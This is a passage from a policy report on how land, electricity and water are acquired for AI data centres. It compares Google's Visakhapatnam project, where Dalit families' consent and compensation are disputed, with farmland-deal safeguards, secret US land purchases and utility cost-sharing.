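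Several Latin American countries restrict foreign buyers. In 2010, Brazil's attorney general ruled that limits on foreigners also applied to foreign-controlled Brazilian companies. The Chinese company Chongqing Grain, which had planned to buy land for soya in Bahia, proposed a processing plant instead. But in 2015 the New York Times reported that the American pension manager TIAA-CREF had continued to acquire Brazilian farmland through a complex structure with a local partner. TIAA-CREF said it had complied with the law.

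Argentina's 2011 law capped foreign ownership at 15% of rural land, nationally and in each province and district. Foreigners owned only about 6% of rural land nationwide and could keep what they already owned, so the cap mattered mainly in a few districts. President Javier Milei repealed the law by decree in December 2023, and a federal court then suspended the repeal.

Limits on foreign investors may also protect the wrong people. Dries found more protest near deals with domestic investors, though the difference was uncertain. Sierra Leone's Act gives citizens priority for large sites and allows them to pay less than the minimum rent. This could help a local farmer expand, but it could also give cheap land to a minister's business partner.

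### Published contracts and unused land

Publishing a contract lets villagers compare what they heard at a meeting with what the company signed. In 2009, Cameroon's government agreed to give SG Sustainable Oils about 73,000 hectares for 99 years. Campaigners obtained the agreement and publicised its terms, including a very low rent. In 2013 the president approved only 19,843 hectares, on a provisional three-year lease. Publication probably helped bring about the smaller, shorter lease, but the company was also facing local protests and trouble over its permits.

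Disclosure may come too late to change anything. Liberia has required resource contracts to be made public since 2009. An audit commissioned by the government's own transparency body found that officials had broken the rules in almost all of the 68 contracts they awarded between 2009 and 2011, but most of those contracts stayed in force. Publishing a draft before anyone signs would help villagers more, because they could still ask for changes.

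Old contracts are hardest to improve when the company has no reason to reopen them. No section of Sierra Leone's Act automatically changes earlier leases, but landowners can cite its standards during a rent review. Villagers near Makeni hoped to use the Act to reclaim rice fields from Sunbird and negotiate a higher rent, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New laws require companies to obtain consent from communities before mining*.

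A rule that returns unused land can discourage companies from leasing more than they need. Under Sierra Leone's Act, land that an investor has not used within five years automatically goes back to its owners. Until then, villagers may farm or graze animals on the idle part if they do not disrupt the business. The earliest leases under the Act will not reach the five-year limit until late 2027, so nobody yet knows whether companies will give up unused land on time.

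India has a similar five-year rule, but the state can put the land in a land bank instead of returning it to the original owners. Governments may also fail to recover land they want back. In January 2026, the Supreme Court overturned Gujarat's decision to reclaim 108 hectares of village grazing land that the state had allotted to an Adani company for a special economic zone nearly two decades earlier, as Gujarat Samachar reported in *SC quashes Gujarat govt order to reclaim grazing land from Adani SEZ* (2026).

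### Do strict rules drive away useful investment?

When Sierra Leone passed new land laws, a director of the plantation group Socfin predicted that they would "block any investment", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New law requires mining companies to obtain express consent of local communities*. He also feared that companies would be open to blackmail. Foreign investors particularly disliked the requirement to reserve 10% of the shares in a land-based project for Sierra Leoneans.

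Investment has not collapsed so far. UNCTAD's *Report on the implementation of the Investment Policy Review* (2025) puts foreign direct investment in Sierra Leone at $186 million in 2022 and an estimated $263 million in 2023, the first full year after the Act. But these figures cover the whole economy, and the government lifted a freeze on new mining exploration licences in 2023. Under the old law, investment had fallen by 85% between 2011 and 2016 because of Ebola and a collapse in iron ore prices. Swings that large would make the effect of a land law hard to see.

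According to records the Indian government released in 2015, land problems accounted for only about 8% of 804 stalled projects. Most of those projects predated the new act, and the list could not include companies that had never applied. Still, the records suggest that land was not the main obstacle to investment at the time.

Delay is probably the more serious drawback. Acquisition under India's act can take four and a half years, and Maharashtra's willingness to pay 25% extra suggests that avoiding the procedure is worth a lot to the state. N. C. Saxena, a former senior official for rural development, told Down To Earth that a better law would give landowners more money and involve less procedure. That would suit willing sellers, but faster procedures could hurt the tenants and herders who would go unnoticed without a hearing.

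A village gains little from leasing land to a company that cannot pay its rent or has no money to plant, so local people lose little if the rules deter such a company. The rules do more harm if they also deter companies with sound projects, but there is too little evidence to say how often that happens.

The table ranks the safeguards by the strength of the evidence that they help. "Moderate" means that at least one study used a comparison group, though not all of these studies were about land deals. "Limited" means that the evidence comes from well-documented cases, and "weak" means that there is little evidence beyond the rule itself.

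| Safeguard | Evidence that it helps | When a government badly wanted the project |
|---|---|---|
| Paralegals | Moderate: trials on land documents and personal disputes | Fairly well: officials agreed to revisit a lease after a paralegal's detention |
| Registered community land | Moderate but mixed: less forest clearing in Peru, no clear effect in Brazil | Mixed: Liberia offered community land to Blue Carbon, but the deal stalled |
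| Moratoria | Moderate: a very small effect on Indonesian forests | Poorly: Cambodia exempted deals it had agreed to in principle |
| Court rulings | Limited: courts returned land in Port Loko and Singur | Well but slowly: Singur took ten years |
| Consent in statute | Limited: higher rent in Ngovokpahun | Poorly: disputed consent at Kasafoni, exemptions in India |
| Published contracts and renegotiation | Limited: a much smaller concession in Cameroon | Mixed: most of Liberia's irregular contracts survived |
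| Size ceilings and ownership limits | Weak: one changed plan in Brazil, evasion in Colombia | Poorly: Cambodia granted adjoining concessions to a senator's companies |
| Return of unused land | Weak: Sierra Leone's rule is still untested | Poorly: Indian states can keep the land in a land bank |

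## How land is acquired for AI data centres

Companies usually get land for AI data centres in one of two ways. A state agency can assemble a site from farms and public land and transfer it to the company, much as a ministry grants a plantation concession. Alternatively, a developer can buy land from private owners, often through a shell company that hides the real buyer. In the first case, people who use the land may have to bargain with officials who badly want the project. In the second, an owner with secure title can refuse to sell, but neighbours have no similar power to refuse the project.

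### Six hundred acres at Visakhapatnam

The closest parallel to a farmland deal is Google's project near Visakhapatnam, a port city in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. In October 2025 Google announced that it would spend $15 billion there over five years. Its partners are the Adani Group, an Indian conglomerate, and the telecoms company Airtel.

Andhra Pradesh first allotted 480 acres and later raised this to 601.4 acres (243 hectares), according to The News Minute's *Vizag Google Adani AI data centre*. Together, the three sites would be just large enough to be included in the Land Matrix. A state agency, the Andhra Pradesh Industrial Infrastructure Corporation, identifies the land and hands it to Google's subsidiary Raiden and its partners, according to NewsMeter's *Andhra government approves transfer of land for Google data center campus*. Formally, the land goes to three companies that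 belong to Adani's infrastructure arm, one for each site.

| Site | Acres | Planned capacity | Environmental clearance | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarluvada | 266.6 | 1,000 MW | 18 April 2026 | Farmland that the state once gave to landless families; overlap with a forest reserve |
| Rambilli | 174.8 | 1,000 MW | 18 April 2026 | No public hearing |
| Adavivaram and Mudasarlova | 160.0 | 512 MW | 10 June 2026 | Temple land; a reservoir and a wildlife sanctuary nearby |

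In July 2026 the state allotted another 91 acres for a logistics park to support the project (Peri, 2026, *Andhra Pradesh government allots 91 acres for logistics park*).

### Land for the landless

Tarluvada is a village of farmers and labourers 34 km from Visakhapatnam. In the 1970s the state gave about 50 landless Dalit families there two acres each, under a conditional title called a D-patta. Dalits belong to castes long treated as untouchable, and 68% of Dalit households in the district still own no land, according to The Wire. A 1977 law banned transfers of D-patta land to keep it out of the market.

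Relli Ramakrishna, one of the recipients, told BehanBox that the families spent nearly ten years clearing thickets and rocks before they could farm (*The Data Center Has Taken Everything*). The government later gave them cashew and mango saplings and dug a well.

Reports put the amount of Dalit land on the data centre site at either around 110 or around 200 acres. The Federal's *Why a nondescript village in Andhra is pinning its hopes* divides the 308 acres the state identified at Tarluvada into 110.61 acres of D-patta land, 89 "encroached", 102 vacant and 7 unclaimed. The D-patta and encroached land add up to about 200 acres, so the higher figure probably includes fields that people farmed without papers. As with customary land in Africa, the amount of Dalit land counted depends on whether decades of use count as a claim.

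Compensation also depended on whether farmers appeared in official records. Deccan Chronicle's *AP Government Starts Paying Farmers Providing Land for Google Data Centre* reported a basic rate of 2 million rupees for farmers with recorded land but 1 million for "encroachers" who were missing from the records.

### Fifty-one signatures

Officials say that 51 holders of D-patta land consented in writing (Potnuru Yasaswini, 2026, *Tarluvada IT Hub*). About that many families received land in the 1970s, so perhaps all of them signed. India's land acquisition act would have required consent from only 70% to 80%, and Andhra Pradesh has exempted projects in industrial corridors from this requirement.

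Ramakrishna and Pyla Kondamma, a former head of the village council, say officials got the signatures by offering in mid-2025 to survey the families' land and correct mistakes in the records. The families had been requesting this for decades. The women say nobody mentioned a data centre. After the survey, officials told them a company was coming, and they learned from other villagers that it was Google.

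Fifteen families agreed early. The rest heard that the state could take the land anyway and that anyone who refused would lose the compensation too. Kondamma told The Wire that she would never give up her land, but she eventually did.

The warning about losing the compensation was probably legally wrong. In 2004 the state's High Court held that people who lose land of this kind to a public project are entitled to the same compensation as full owners. A paralegal could have told the families this before they signed.

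Ramakrishna and Kondamma are two of the project's most vocal opponents, but some of their neighbours welcomed it. Bali Venkatrao, a former deputy village head, gave up 4.08 acres of D-patta land and told The Federal he was happy Google was coming. An unemployed chemistry graduate hoped to find work close to home. The village head, who belongs to the state's ruling party, said that all but four or five farmers were willing to sell, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Land acquisition for Google picks up in Tarluwada*.

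Brokers complicated the negotiations. Deccan Chronicle reported that the local legislator promised strict action against brokers who were misleading farmers about prices, and that farmers complained that someone had filed cases in their names over the land without telling them.

Some villagers probably sold gladly and others under pressure. If the two women's account is accurate, officials measured their families' land before disclosing the project and then threatened the families with losing everything, so their consent was neither informed nor free. The 51 signatures cannot show how many other families were in the same position.

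### Five million rupees an acre, then four

The state first offered a basic rate of 1.7 million rupees an acre for D-patta land and raised it to 2 million after farmers objected. Actual payments were two and a half times the basic rate, so the increase raised them from 4.25 million to 5 million rupees an acre.

In October 2025 Venkatrao expected 5 million rupees an acre, a fifth of an acre of other land for each acre surrendered, and a shop in a new complex. Kondamma says officials later deducted 1 million rupees an acre for the replacement plot, leaving 4 million, or about $41,000. *Google faces backlash against India data centre* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that another farmer told the news agency AFP she had received just over $82,000 for two acres, which fits the lower rate.

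The deduction values the new plot at 5 million rupees an acre, the same price the state had offered for the farmland. The exchange would be reasonable if the families got the plots, but almost eight months after they gave up their land, Kondamma said they had received none of the promised plots, jobs or shops. The state government told AFP that it was building new housing and handing it over to people who had lived on the site.

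The cash payment was high relative to income from the harvest, much more so than Addax's payments in Sierra Leone. Kondamma earned about 80,000 rupees an acre each year after expenses. If she could invest 4 million rupees at 2% above inflation, the return would replace that income indefinitely.

Replacing the land would be much harder. A property developer told The Federal that many farmers around Tarluvada had seen their land double in value. Brokers were offering villagers 11.5 million rupees an acre, though the local legislator called such offers false promises. At that price, 4 million rupees would buy about a third of an acre. Kondamma expected families to divide the money among five or six children. Casual work pays around 300 rupees a day, so matching a year's income from her two acres would take more than 530 days of work.

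The survey reduced some payments further. Kondamma says she farmed two acres, but her old document listed 1.8 and the new record showed only 1.6. At 4 million rupees an acre, the 0.4-acre difference is worth 1.6 million rupees. Ramakrishna says his family surrendered four acres but was paid for two.

### Approval in nine days

Two of the Adani companies applied for environmental clearance on 9 April 2026. A state expert committee discussed their proposals the next day, and the state authority approved both on 18 April. The chief minister laid the foundation stone ten days later.

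Approval could be this fast because officials classed each site as an ordinary building project. Indian rules do not require an environmental impact assessment or a public hearing for buildings with less than 150,000 square metres of floor space, and each site had around 149,000. Floor space is a poor measure of a data centre's effects. The two sites would need 1,626 megawatts of power and more than 350 backup diesel generators.

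The state authority acknowledged that nearly 90% of the Tarluvada site was in a forest reserve, but disregarded this because a survey map showed no forest there. A wildlife sanctuary is 1.53 km away. E. A. S. Sarma, a retired senior civil servant, argues that this should have sent the project to the national government for a stricter review. At the Adavivaram site, satellite images that BehanBox obtained showed clearing in February, months before the company applied for approval.

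Google says independent experts assess the effects on water, power, noise and wildlife 12 to 24 months before a project begins. But without a hearing, villagers had no formal chance to question the findings or the plans. In Finland, by contrast, an authority recently ordered work on two Google sites to stop until mandatory assessments were complete.

### Water and power

Visakhapatnam gets about 410 million litres of water a day but needs about 480 million, so residents have good reason to worry about a large new user. According to the filings, the proposed data centres at Tarluvada and Rambilli would together need about half a million litres a day, roughly 0.1% of the city's supply.

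This figure is low because Google plans to cool the servers with air. BehanBox reports that a 100-megawatt data centre can use up to 2 million litres of water a day. At that rate, the three sites, whose filings list 2.1 gigawatts of power, would use about 42 million litres a day, equal to 60% of the city's shortfall. Alexander Smith, Google's head of infrastructure and energy for the Asia-Pacific region, said in The New Indian Express' *Power, water, jobs* (2026) that the company chose air cooling because its own study had found pressure on the local watershed. If Google keeps to this plan, the project should not add much to the city's shortage.

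The third site poses a different risk, which would exist even if the data centre used no water. Opponents say the site is directly uphill from the Mudasarlova Reservoir, which supplies drinking water, and that construction could block seven streams that feed the reservoir. They also say officials approved the site without an independent study of the water flows.

Google announced a one-gigawatt campus, but the project's electricity demand has since grown. *What India's Forest Rights Act Can Teach Us About Data Centers* (Patil, 2026) cites clearance papers for 2.51 gigawatts, which matches the combined capacity of the three sites. Google does not disclose the capacity of individual sites.

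In April 2026 Andhra Pradesh became the first Indian state to give Google a licence to buy and distribute power itself, according to BehanBox. Sarma expects the state's utilities to lose revenue as a result. Large customers in India usually pay higher rates, which help keep electricity cheap for farmers and households, and Google may avoid that contribution. Smith says Google pays the full cost of the grid upgrades it needs and plans to invest in new clean energy near Visakhapatnam. These measures would help, but they don't replace what Google would have paid towards other people's bills.

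### 1,725 jobs or 188,000?

The state has promoted the project with an estimate of about 188,000 jobs. *Why Aren't the Data Centres Paying Us?* (Chavaly, 2026) reports that company filings list 1,725 permanent and 200 temporary jobs once the data centres are running, and 90 permanent and 400 temporary jobs during construction. The construction figure looks far too low for a $15 billion project.

The two totals measure different things. The larger one is a forecast for 2028 to 2032 and seems to include jobs the project might create in other businesses. For it to come true, each permanent job at the sites would have to support more than 100 others, which is hard to believe.

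Even the lower figure works out at about 700 jobs per 100 hectares, compared with 12 per 100 hectares at the oil palm company in Sierra Leone. But Chavaly cites industry data suggesting that a hyperscale data centre may need only 30 to 60 permanent staff on site. Three data centres with that many staff would provide between 37 and 74 jobs per 100 hectares, fewer than small farms do on cultivated land. Former farmers may also find it hard to qualify, since only 47% of Tarluvada's residents could read and write in the 2011 census. The jobs promised to families who gave up land were contract positions.

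BehanBox puts the state's incentives at more than 220 billion rupees, or about $1.3 million for each permanent job in the filings. Part of this is probably tax the state would not have collected if Google had gone elsewhere, so the true cost may be lower. The national government has also offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047.

Paying 5 million rupees an acre for all 308 acres at Tarluvada would have cost about 1.5 billion rupees, less than 1% of the incentives. The state could therefore have afforded to offer each family another farm, even if it had to pay well above the market price.

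### Court cases while construction continues

AsiaOne's *Google's $19b India data centre project battles water, wildlife concerns* (2026) reported that by August 2026 workers had stripped a hillside above the site to red earth and cut it into terraces. That month the Andhra Pradesh High Court heard a petition from Bolisetty Satyanarayana, an environmental activist who wants construction halted until full impact studies are done. He also wants the state to return the 160 acres at Adavivaram to a Hindu temple, but the state says it leased this land rather than transferring it.

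The state's lawyer told the court on 24 August that officials were following the law and taking care to protect the environment, according to *Google-Adani data centre will not affect environment* (Pratap, 2026). *PIL In AP High Court Challenges Google-Adani Data Centre Project At Visakhapatnam* (Verma, 2026) reported in mid-September that the case was still pending.

A former city councillor has separately challenged the third site's clearance before the National Green Tribunal, India's environmental court. *NGT seeks Centre's response to plea against clearance* (Thyagarajan, 2026) reported on 16 October that the tribunal had asked the national government to respond and set the next hearing for 26 October. Neither court had ruled on the project's legality by then.

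Delay favours the project because, as at Singur, builders could cover the fields before opponents win in court. By late September, officials had finished registering 425 acres in the names of two companies, according to the Telugu-language newspaper Andhrajyothy (2026).

### A planned AI city at Bidadi

A project can affect farmers long before anyone takes their land, as it has in Bidadi, near Bengaluru in Karnataka. For nearly two decades the area was a "red zone", reserved for a township that the state never built. Kava and Karunakaran report in *Bidadi farmers resist AI city land acquisition after years under red zone* that Karnataka has now begun acquiring the land for an "AI-powered city". Farmers are contesting the plan and worry about their livelihoods, the compensation and whether anyone will seek their consent.

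A planned township includes much more than data centres, so not all of this land would be for AI. The long wait could reduce farmers' compensation. Buyers tend to avoid land that the state may take, which holds down prices, and valuers may base compensation on recent local sales.

People with no recognised claim to their land can lose it with even less warning. In June 2024, the authorities in Mumbai demolished Jai Bhim Nagar, a settlement of about 650 mostly Dalit households. The developer of the surrounding township plans to build a data centre there, though it is not clear that this was the reason for the demolition. According to The Wire, court-appointed investigators found that the body that ordered the demolition had no authority to do so. Most of the residents have left.

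Some farmers have also used local elections to object. *From US midterms to AP local body polls* (Meenakshi and Singaravel, 2026) reports that two farmers in Bhogapuram, near Visakhapatnam, won local seats in November 2026 by campaigning against a data centre that the Indian company Reliance had proposed.

### Private purchases and secret buyers in the United States

In the United States, developers buy most data centre land from private owners. A developer often starts with an option, a contract that gives it the right to buy at a fixed price within a set period. It pays the owner a small fee while it applies for planning permission and a grid connection, and can drop the option if it cannot get both. The contract may forbid the owner from discussing the terms.

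Keeping the buyer's identity secret can save the developer a lot of money. Suppose a developer needs ten farms of 100 acres each. The land is worth $10,000 an acre for farming, but the developer would pay up to $60,000. If nine of the owners don't know about the project, they may sell for $12,000 an acre. If they knew what the land was worth to the developer and held out for $60,000, they would receive another $43 million between them.

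Developers have reasonable grounds for keeping their plans secret at first. Once people know that a rich company needs the whole site, the last owner to sell can demand an extreme price, and speculators may buy nearby land. Many proposed sites are also never developed, so early publicity could alarm people needlessly.

These arguments are weaker when public officials also agree to keep quiet, because residents at a public hearing cannot look into the record of a company nobody will name. In 2018 the city of Midlothian, Texas, approved more than $10 million in tax breaks for a company called Sharka. The Washington Post reported the next year that residents had learned only later that Google was behind it. Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, found in 2025 that 25 of 31 Virginia localities with existing or proposed data centres had signed non-disclosure agreements.

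State agencies can be just as secretive. The Human Rights Forum, an Indian civil liberties group, used India's freedom of information law to ask how the Visakhapatnam land had passed between departments. BehanBox reports that officials refused to answer, citing commercial confidentiality.

### What a secure title protects

An owner with secure title can refuse to sell. Mervin Raudabaugh, a farmer in Pennsylvania, turned down about $16 million for 261 acres and instead sold the development rights for around $2 million, so that the land would stay a farm. In Kentucky, Ida Huddleston and her daughter Delsia Bare refused $26 million for part of their family's farm.

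The offer in Pennsylvania was $60,000 an acre, about one and a half times the cash payment at Tarluvada. The more important difference was that Raudabaugh could refuse it and carry on farming. Being able to refuse helps even owners who want to sell, because a developer has to offer enough to persuade them.

A farm owner can refuse to sell, but this does not protect anyone else, since the developer may be able to buy the neighbours' land and build around the farm. If the owner does sell, people nearby may have to live with noise, traffic and pressure on their wells. They can usually speak at a hearing on planning permission, but their consent is not required. Tenants can lose their fields in the United States too. Farmers there rent about 39% of farmland, and a tenant whose landlord sells has only the protection the lease provides.

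Neighbours may not be able to rely on a deed to restrict how land is used. In Taylor, Texas, a landowner deeded farmland in 1999 on the condition that it be used as a park. The land later changed hands, and the city's development corporation sold part of it for a data centre. Neighbours sued to enforce the condition, but a judge dismissed their case in 2025.

Developers can include neighbours by paying them. The backers of one US project have offered $10,000 to each of up to 4,500 households if it wins approval, or as much as $45 million in total. This would reach people who have no land to sell, but a household beside the cooling fans would receive the same amount as one that will never hear them. If the nearest 100 homes each lost $40,000 in value, their owners would each still be $30,000 worse off after the payment, while thousands of other households would have a reason to support the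 project.

### Tax revenue and jobs in Virginia

The best argument for data centres is the tax revenue they can bring to local governments. Virginia has more of them than any other US state, and its counties can tax the computers inside as well as the buildings. In *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, which evaluates policy for the state legislature, found that the industry provided between less than 1% and 31% of local revenue in five localities with established data centres. At the upper end, that revenue can pay for schools or allow lower taxes on homes, and a data centre brings few extra pupils or cars to the area.

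Most of the jobs are in construction. The commission found that a typical data centre of 250,000 square feet employs about 1,500 workers at the peak of construction but about 50 once it is running, roughly half of them contractors. It used a model to estimate that the industry supports 74,000 jobs across Virginia, including those at suppliers and other businesses. That figure depends on construction continuing.

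Virginia also subsidises this growth by exempting data centres from sales tax on their equipment, which was worth $928 million in the 2023 financial year. The state bears much of that cost, while most of the property tax goes to a few counties, so a county can gain a lot from a data centre even if the state as a whole gains much less.

Tarluvada cannot expect the same benefits just because it has a large data centre. Its residents would gain from the tax only if the state collected some despite its incentives to the companies and spent part of it in the village. They have instead been promised contract jobs, shops and small plots, and the state could keep those promises at little cost compared with what it is giving the companies.

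## How power and water are acquired for AI data centres

A company that wants a field has to deal with its owner, even if it ignores everyone else who uses the land. But many people share a power grid or river basin, and a new user can raise their bills or lower their water table without buying anything from them. No one asks for their consent. Utilities, regulators and water agencies decide for them.

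### From a connection request to a household bill

In the United States, a developer starts by asking the local utility for a connection of a certain size. Engineers study whether the existing lines and power plants could serve the site at peak demand, and what the utility would have to build if they couldn't. The developer usually pays for equipment that only it will use, such as the line to its site. The utility recovers the cost of shared equipment from its customers over decades.

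A state regulator decides how much the utility can collect, including a return on its investment, and divides the total among households, businesses and large users. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method of dividing costs depends on the type of cost. Regulators may divide fuel costs by each group's total electricity use, and the cost of lines and plants by each group's use at peak times.

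Suppose an upgrade costs $60 million a year and the regulator charges 30% of it to a data centre. The data centre pays $18 million, which leaves $42 million for everyone else. If 700,000 households share that equally, each pays $60 a year.

If the data centre closes while the utility is still recovering the cost, the households have to cover the whole $60 million, or about $86 each. But they could also save money, because the data centre's rates may include a contribution to older lines and plants that the households would otherwise pay for. If it contributes $50 million a year, that exceeds the $42 million, and each household saves about $11. According to ESIG's *Impacts of Large Loads on Electricity Rates*, other customers' rates tend to fall if a new user pays more than the extra cost of serving it, and to rise if it pays less.

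A new substation might serve both a data centre and a growing suburb, and there is no single correct way to split the cost. Harvard ELI's *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025) argues that it is almost impossible to verify utilities' assurances to regulators that their deals with technology companies won't raise other people's bills.

### Higher prices for everyone's electricity

Data centres may add more to household electricity bills by raising wholesale prices than through the cost of new power lines. In a wholesale electricity market, the most expensive plant needed to meet demand sets the price paid to every plant. A data centre that brings a more expensive plant into use can therefore raise the price of electricity that households were already buying.

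*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models what would happen in Texas if developers built all 371 announced data centre projects, with a combined capacity of 38.9 gigawatts, by 2030. In the main case, household electricity would cost 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour between May and October, or about $16 more a month for a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Wholesale prices would account for 68% of the increase and transmission charges for the other 32%.

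The data centres in this model paid about 30% of the annual cost of the new lines, the same share as in the example above. If they had paid all of it, households would still have faced the wholesale increase of 1.12 cents. Allowing new gas plants beside the data centres reduced the total increase to 0.92 cents, mainly by lowering wholesale prices.

Many announced projects will never go ahead, so this is not a forecast. But even with only a quarter of the demand, Zhou and colleagues found a wholesale increase of 0.67 cents. They used a simplified network and left out winter. The total ranged from 1.28 to 2.26 cents depending on which year's weather they used.

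More direct evidence of higher wholesale costs comes from PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, DC. PJM uses auctions to pay power plants to be available when demand peaks. It bases the amount of capacity it buys on demand forecasts, so customers can end up paying for capacity to serve data centres that do not yet exist.

The *Market Monitor Report* (2026) by Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, attributes $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in capacity charges for 2028/29 to data centres. Over the last four auctions, their share was $29.4 billion, or 46%. Utility Dive (2026) reported that these charges made up 9% of the wholesale cost of power in PJM from January to July 2026. That leaves out any effect data centres had on the price of the electricity itself.

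Beer and colleagues estimate that growing demand, mostly from data centres, caused about half of the jump in PJM's capacity prices between the auctions for 2024/25 and 2025/26. Plant closures and changes to the market rules caused the rest.

To pay for new power plants, the governors of the PJM states and federal officials called for a special purchase of capacity for data centres, with 15-year contracts. According to Charles River Associates, utilities with data centres in their areas would pay first, and utilities that were short of capacity would cover the rest. A utility could pass its share on to households unless its regulator prevented this.

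### Have bills gone up?

Until 2024, data centres seem to have had little effect on the average household's bill. New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Are Data Centers Raising Your Electric Bill?* (2026) describes a study of 2,277 data centres in 24 states from 2014 to 2024. Bills in postcodes with a data centre were about $2 a month higher, but compared with places that had started with similar bills, the difference was only $0.90 and could have been due to chance. The study also found no clear effect across whole utility areas, which is a better test because utilities usually charge the same rates throughout their area.

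*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) estimates that doubling a state's data centre capacity lowered household electricity prices by 3.5% between 2015 and 2024. Developers may choose states where they expect cheap power, which would make data centres look better for prices than they are. To avoid this bias, the researchers predicted data centre growth from a 1947 plan for interstate highways, since data centres need fibre-optic cables, which often follow highways.

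This method compares states in the same region, and those with more planned highways may have cheaper power for other reasons. A simpler comparison of changes within each state showed a fall of only 0.3%. Two of the three researchers work at EPRI, a research institute that gets much of its funding from utilities. The researchers warn that shortages of turbines and transformers could reverse the effect.

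Georgia Tech's *The economic impact of data centers* reports that electricity prices rose by about 5% after a data centre arrived, in areas where the researchers could measure the effect cleanly. Employment rose by about 3.5% in the average host county, but counties outside metropolitan areas had no measurable gain.

In a review funded by the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, Beer and colleagues examined 11 studies and found no evidence that other customers had subsidised data centres in the past. This is plausible because many utilities had spare capacity and could spread their fixed costs over more sales. But the sites planned for AI are much larger, and supply is tighter. Harvard Magazine's *How AI Could Be Raising Your Energy Bill* (2025) cites a projection that Virginians could pay $150 to $450 more a year by 2040 if the state doesn't change how it divides costs.

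### When a large user lowers costs

In August 2026, Indiana Michigan Power (2026) proposed to cut its Indiana customers' bills by $59 million in 2027, or about $100 a year for a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month. It also offered to freeze household rates for three years. T&D World reports that the company credits growing demand and revenue from large customers, including data centres. The proposal still needs the regulator's decision, which the company expects in June 2027. Customers' rates had already fallen twice in 2026.

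Kentucky Power, which belongs to the same parent company, has been losing customers. Its average customer now pays $11 more a month after a rate increase, according to the public radio station WEKU (2026). Two utilities are too few to prove that data centres made the difference, but one would expect this contrast when fixed costs are spread over more users at one utility and fewer at the other.

Households benefit only if the regulator passes on the savings. Burgess (2026) warns in an opinion piece, *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?*, that some utilities combine up-to-date costs with old sales figures when they ask for new rates. If a utility's costs rise from $1 billion to $1.1 billion while its sales grow from 10 to 12 billion kilowatt-hours, the average price per kilowatt-hour should fall from 10 cents to 9.2 cents. But if the regulator uses the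 old sales figure, it will set the price at 11 cents, and the utility will collect $220 million more than its costs.

### Large-load tariffs

Regulators increasingly put data centres under a large-load tariff, a price and contract written for very large users and meant to make them pay the costs they cause. Beer and colleagues count at least 38 new ones since 2018, 30 of them in 2025 and 2026. The American Public Power Association summarises a review of 55 tariffs and similar arrangements by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consultancy. Most of the terms are designed for a customer that uses less power than it asked for, or leaves early:

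| Term | What it protects against |
|---|---|
| Minimum monthly bill | The utility builds for a large user that then needs much less |
| Minimum contract length | The user leaves before it has paid for much of the upgrade |
| Collateral | The user goes bankrupt |
| Exit fee | The user cancels or cuts back while others are still paying for the equipment |
| Schedule for increasing demand | New equipment stands idle while the user slowly expands |

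The median minimum contract length in tariffs proposed since 2025 is 12 years, up from 5 in earlier ones, but a power line can last 40 years or more. In the example above, if the data centre left after 12 years without paying an exit fee, households would then have to cover its $18 million a year unless another large user took its place.

Ohio's experience suggests these terms can also discourage speculation. In 2025, the state's regulator required new data centres in AEP Ohio's area to pay for at least 85% of the power they had reserved, even if they used less, for up to 12 years. The utility later said requests for connections had fallen from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Some of the projects no longer seeking connections were probably duplicates or unlikely to be built, and households could otherwise have paid to prepare the grid for them.

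Oregon has gone further by creating a separate class of electricity customer for data centres. In July 2026, its regulators raised data centre rates at the state's largest electric utility under a law that *Oregon regulators hike power rates for data centers* (Plautz, 2026) calls the first in the nation. Households and other businesses got a small rate cut, according to *Data Centers Pay More To PGE* (Z100 Portland, 2026).

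The federal government has moved more slowly. The Energy Department proposed making large users pay for all the network upgrades they require, according to White & Case. In June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission declined to take over the connection process. Latitude Media reports that the commission instead told regional grid operators, except the one in Texas, to justify or revise their rules. The House of Representatives passed a bill against cost shifting in September. Analysts quoted in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (Howland, 2026) expected the bill mostly to reinforce what states were already doing.

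Even a tariff that charges a data centre for every new line does not cover the data centre's effect on wholesale prices, which was the larger part of the increase in the Texas model.

### Land for solar farms, wind farms and power lines

A data centre can require far more land for its electricity than for its buildings. A one-gigawatt site would need about 4,000 megawatts of solar panels to match its annual electricity use, assuming the panels produce a quarter of their maximum output on average. At two hectares per megawatt, the solar farms would cover 8,000 hectares, or 33 times the area of the three Visakhapatnam sites. A gas or nuclear plant would take up much less land, though drilling and mining for fuel would affect land elsewhere.

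The Land Matrix report on the energy transition found that about 25% of renewable energy projects overlap with mapped Indigenous or community land, as do about 50% of concessions to mine minerals such as lithium and copper. About 230 million people lived within the boundaries of planned projects in 2025. These figures include many speculative claims. They also cover energy for every purpose, so AI is responsible for only part of them. People living inside a project's boundary don't always lose land, since farmers can usually keep working between wind turbines.

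Energy developers use some of the same methods as plantation companies. In *Territorializing the Green Transition*, Rangkla describes how brokers in Thailand assemble farmland for solar companies, and how wind companies use legal loopholes to lease plots from a land reform programme. Rangkla argues that these practices strengthen local elites and make rural people's hold on land less secure.

Landowners have a harder time refusing a power line than an offer from a data centre. A power company usually needs only the right to cross a property, and the law often lets it obtain that right through the courts even if the owner objects. In Maryland, the energy company PSEG plans a 67-mile line across three counties, partly to serve growing demand from data centres in the region, including those in Virginia. If its corridor is 150 feet wide, the line will cover about 490 hectares. Many owners would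 not let surveyors onto their farms, so PSEG sued them, and in 2025 a federal judge granted it access.

### How much water a data centre uses

Withdrawal is the water a site takes from a river, aquifer or pipe, and consumption is the part it doesn't return, mostly because it evaporates. Jordan Macknick and colleagues (2012) found that a typical coal plant that passes river water through once withdraws about 138 litres per kilowatt-hour but consumes only about 1. A coal plant with cooling towers withdraws about 4 litres and consumes 2.6. Cooling towers therefore let a plant run without a large river, but they leave less water for people downstream.

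Data centres use water on site mainly for cooling. The amount depends on how the building gets rid of its heat:

| Cooling | Litres on site per kilowatt-hour of computing | Litres a day at 100 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
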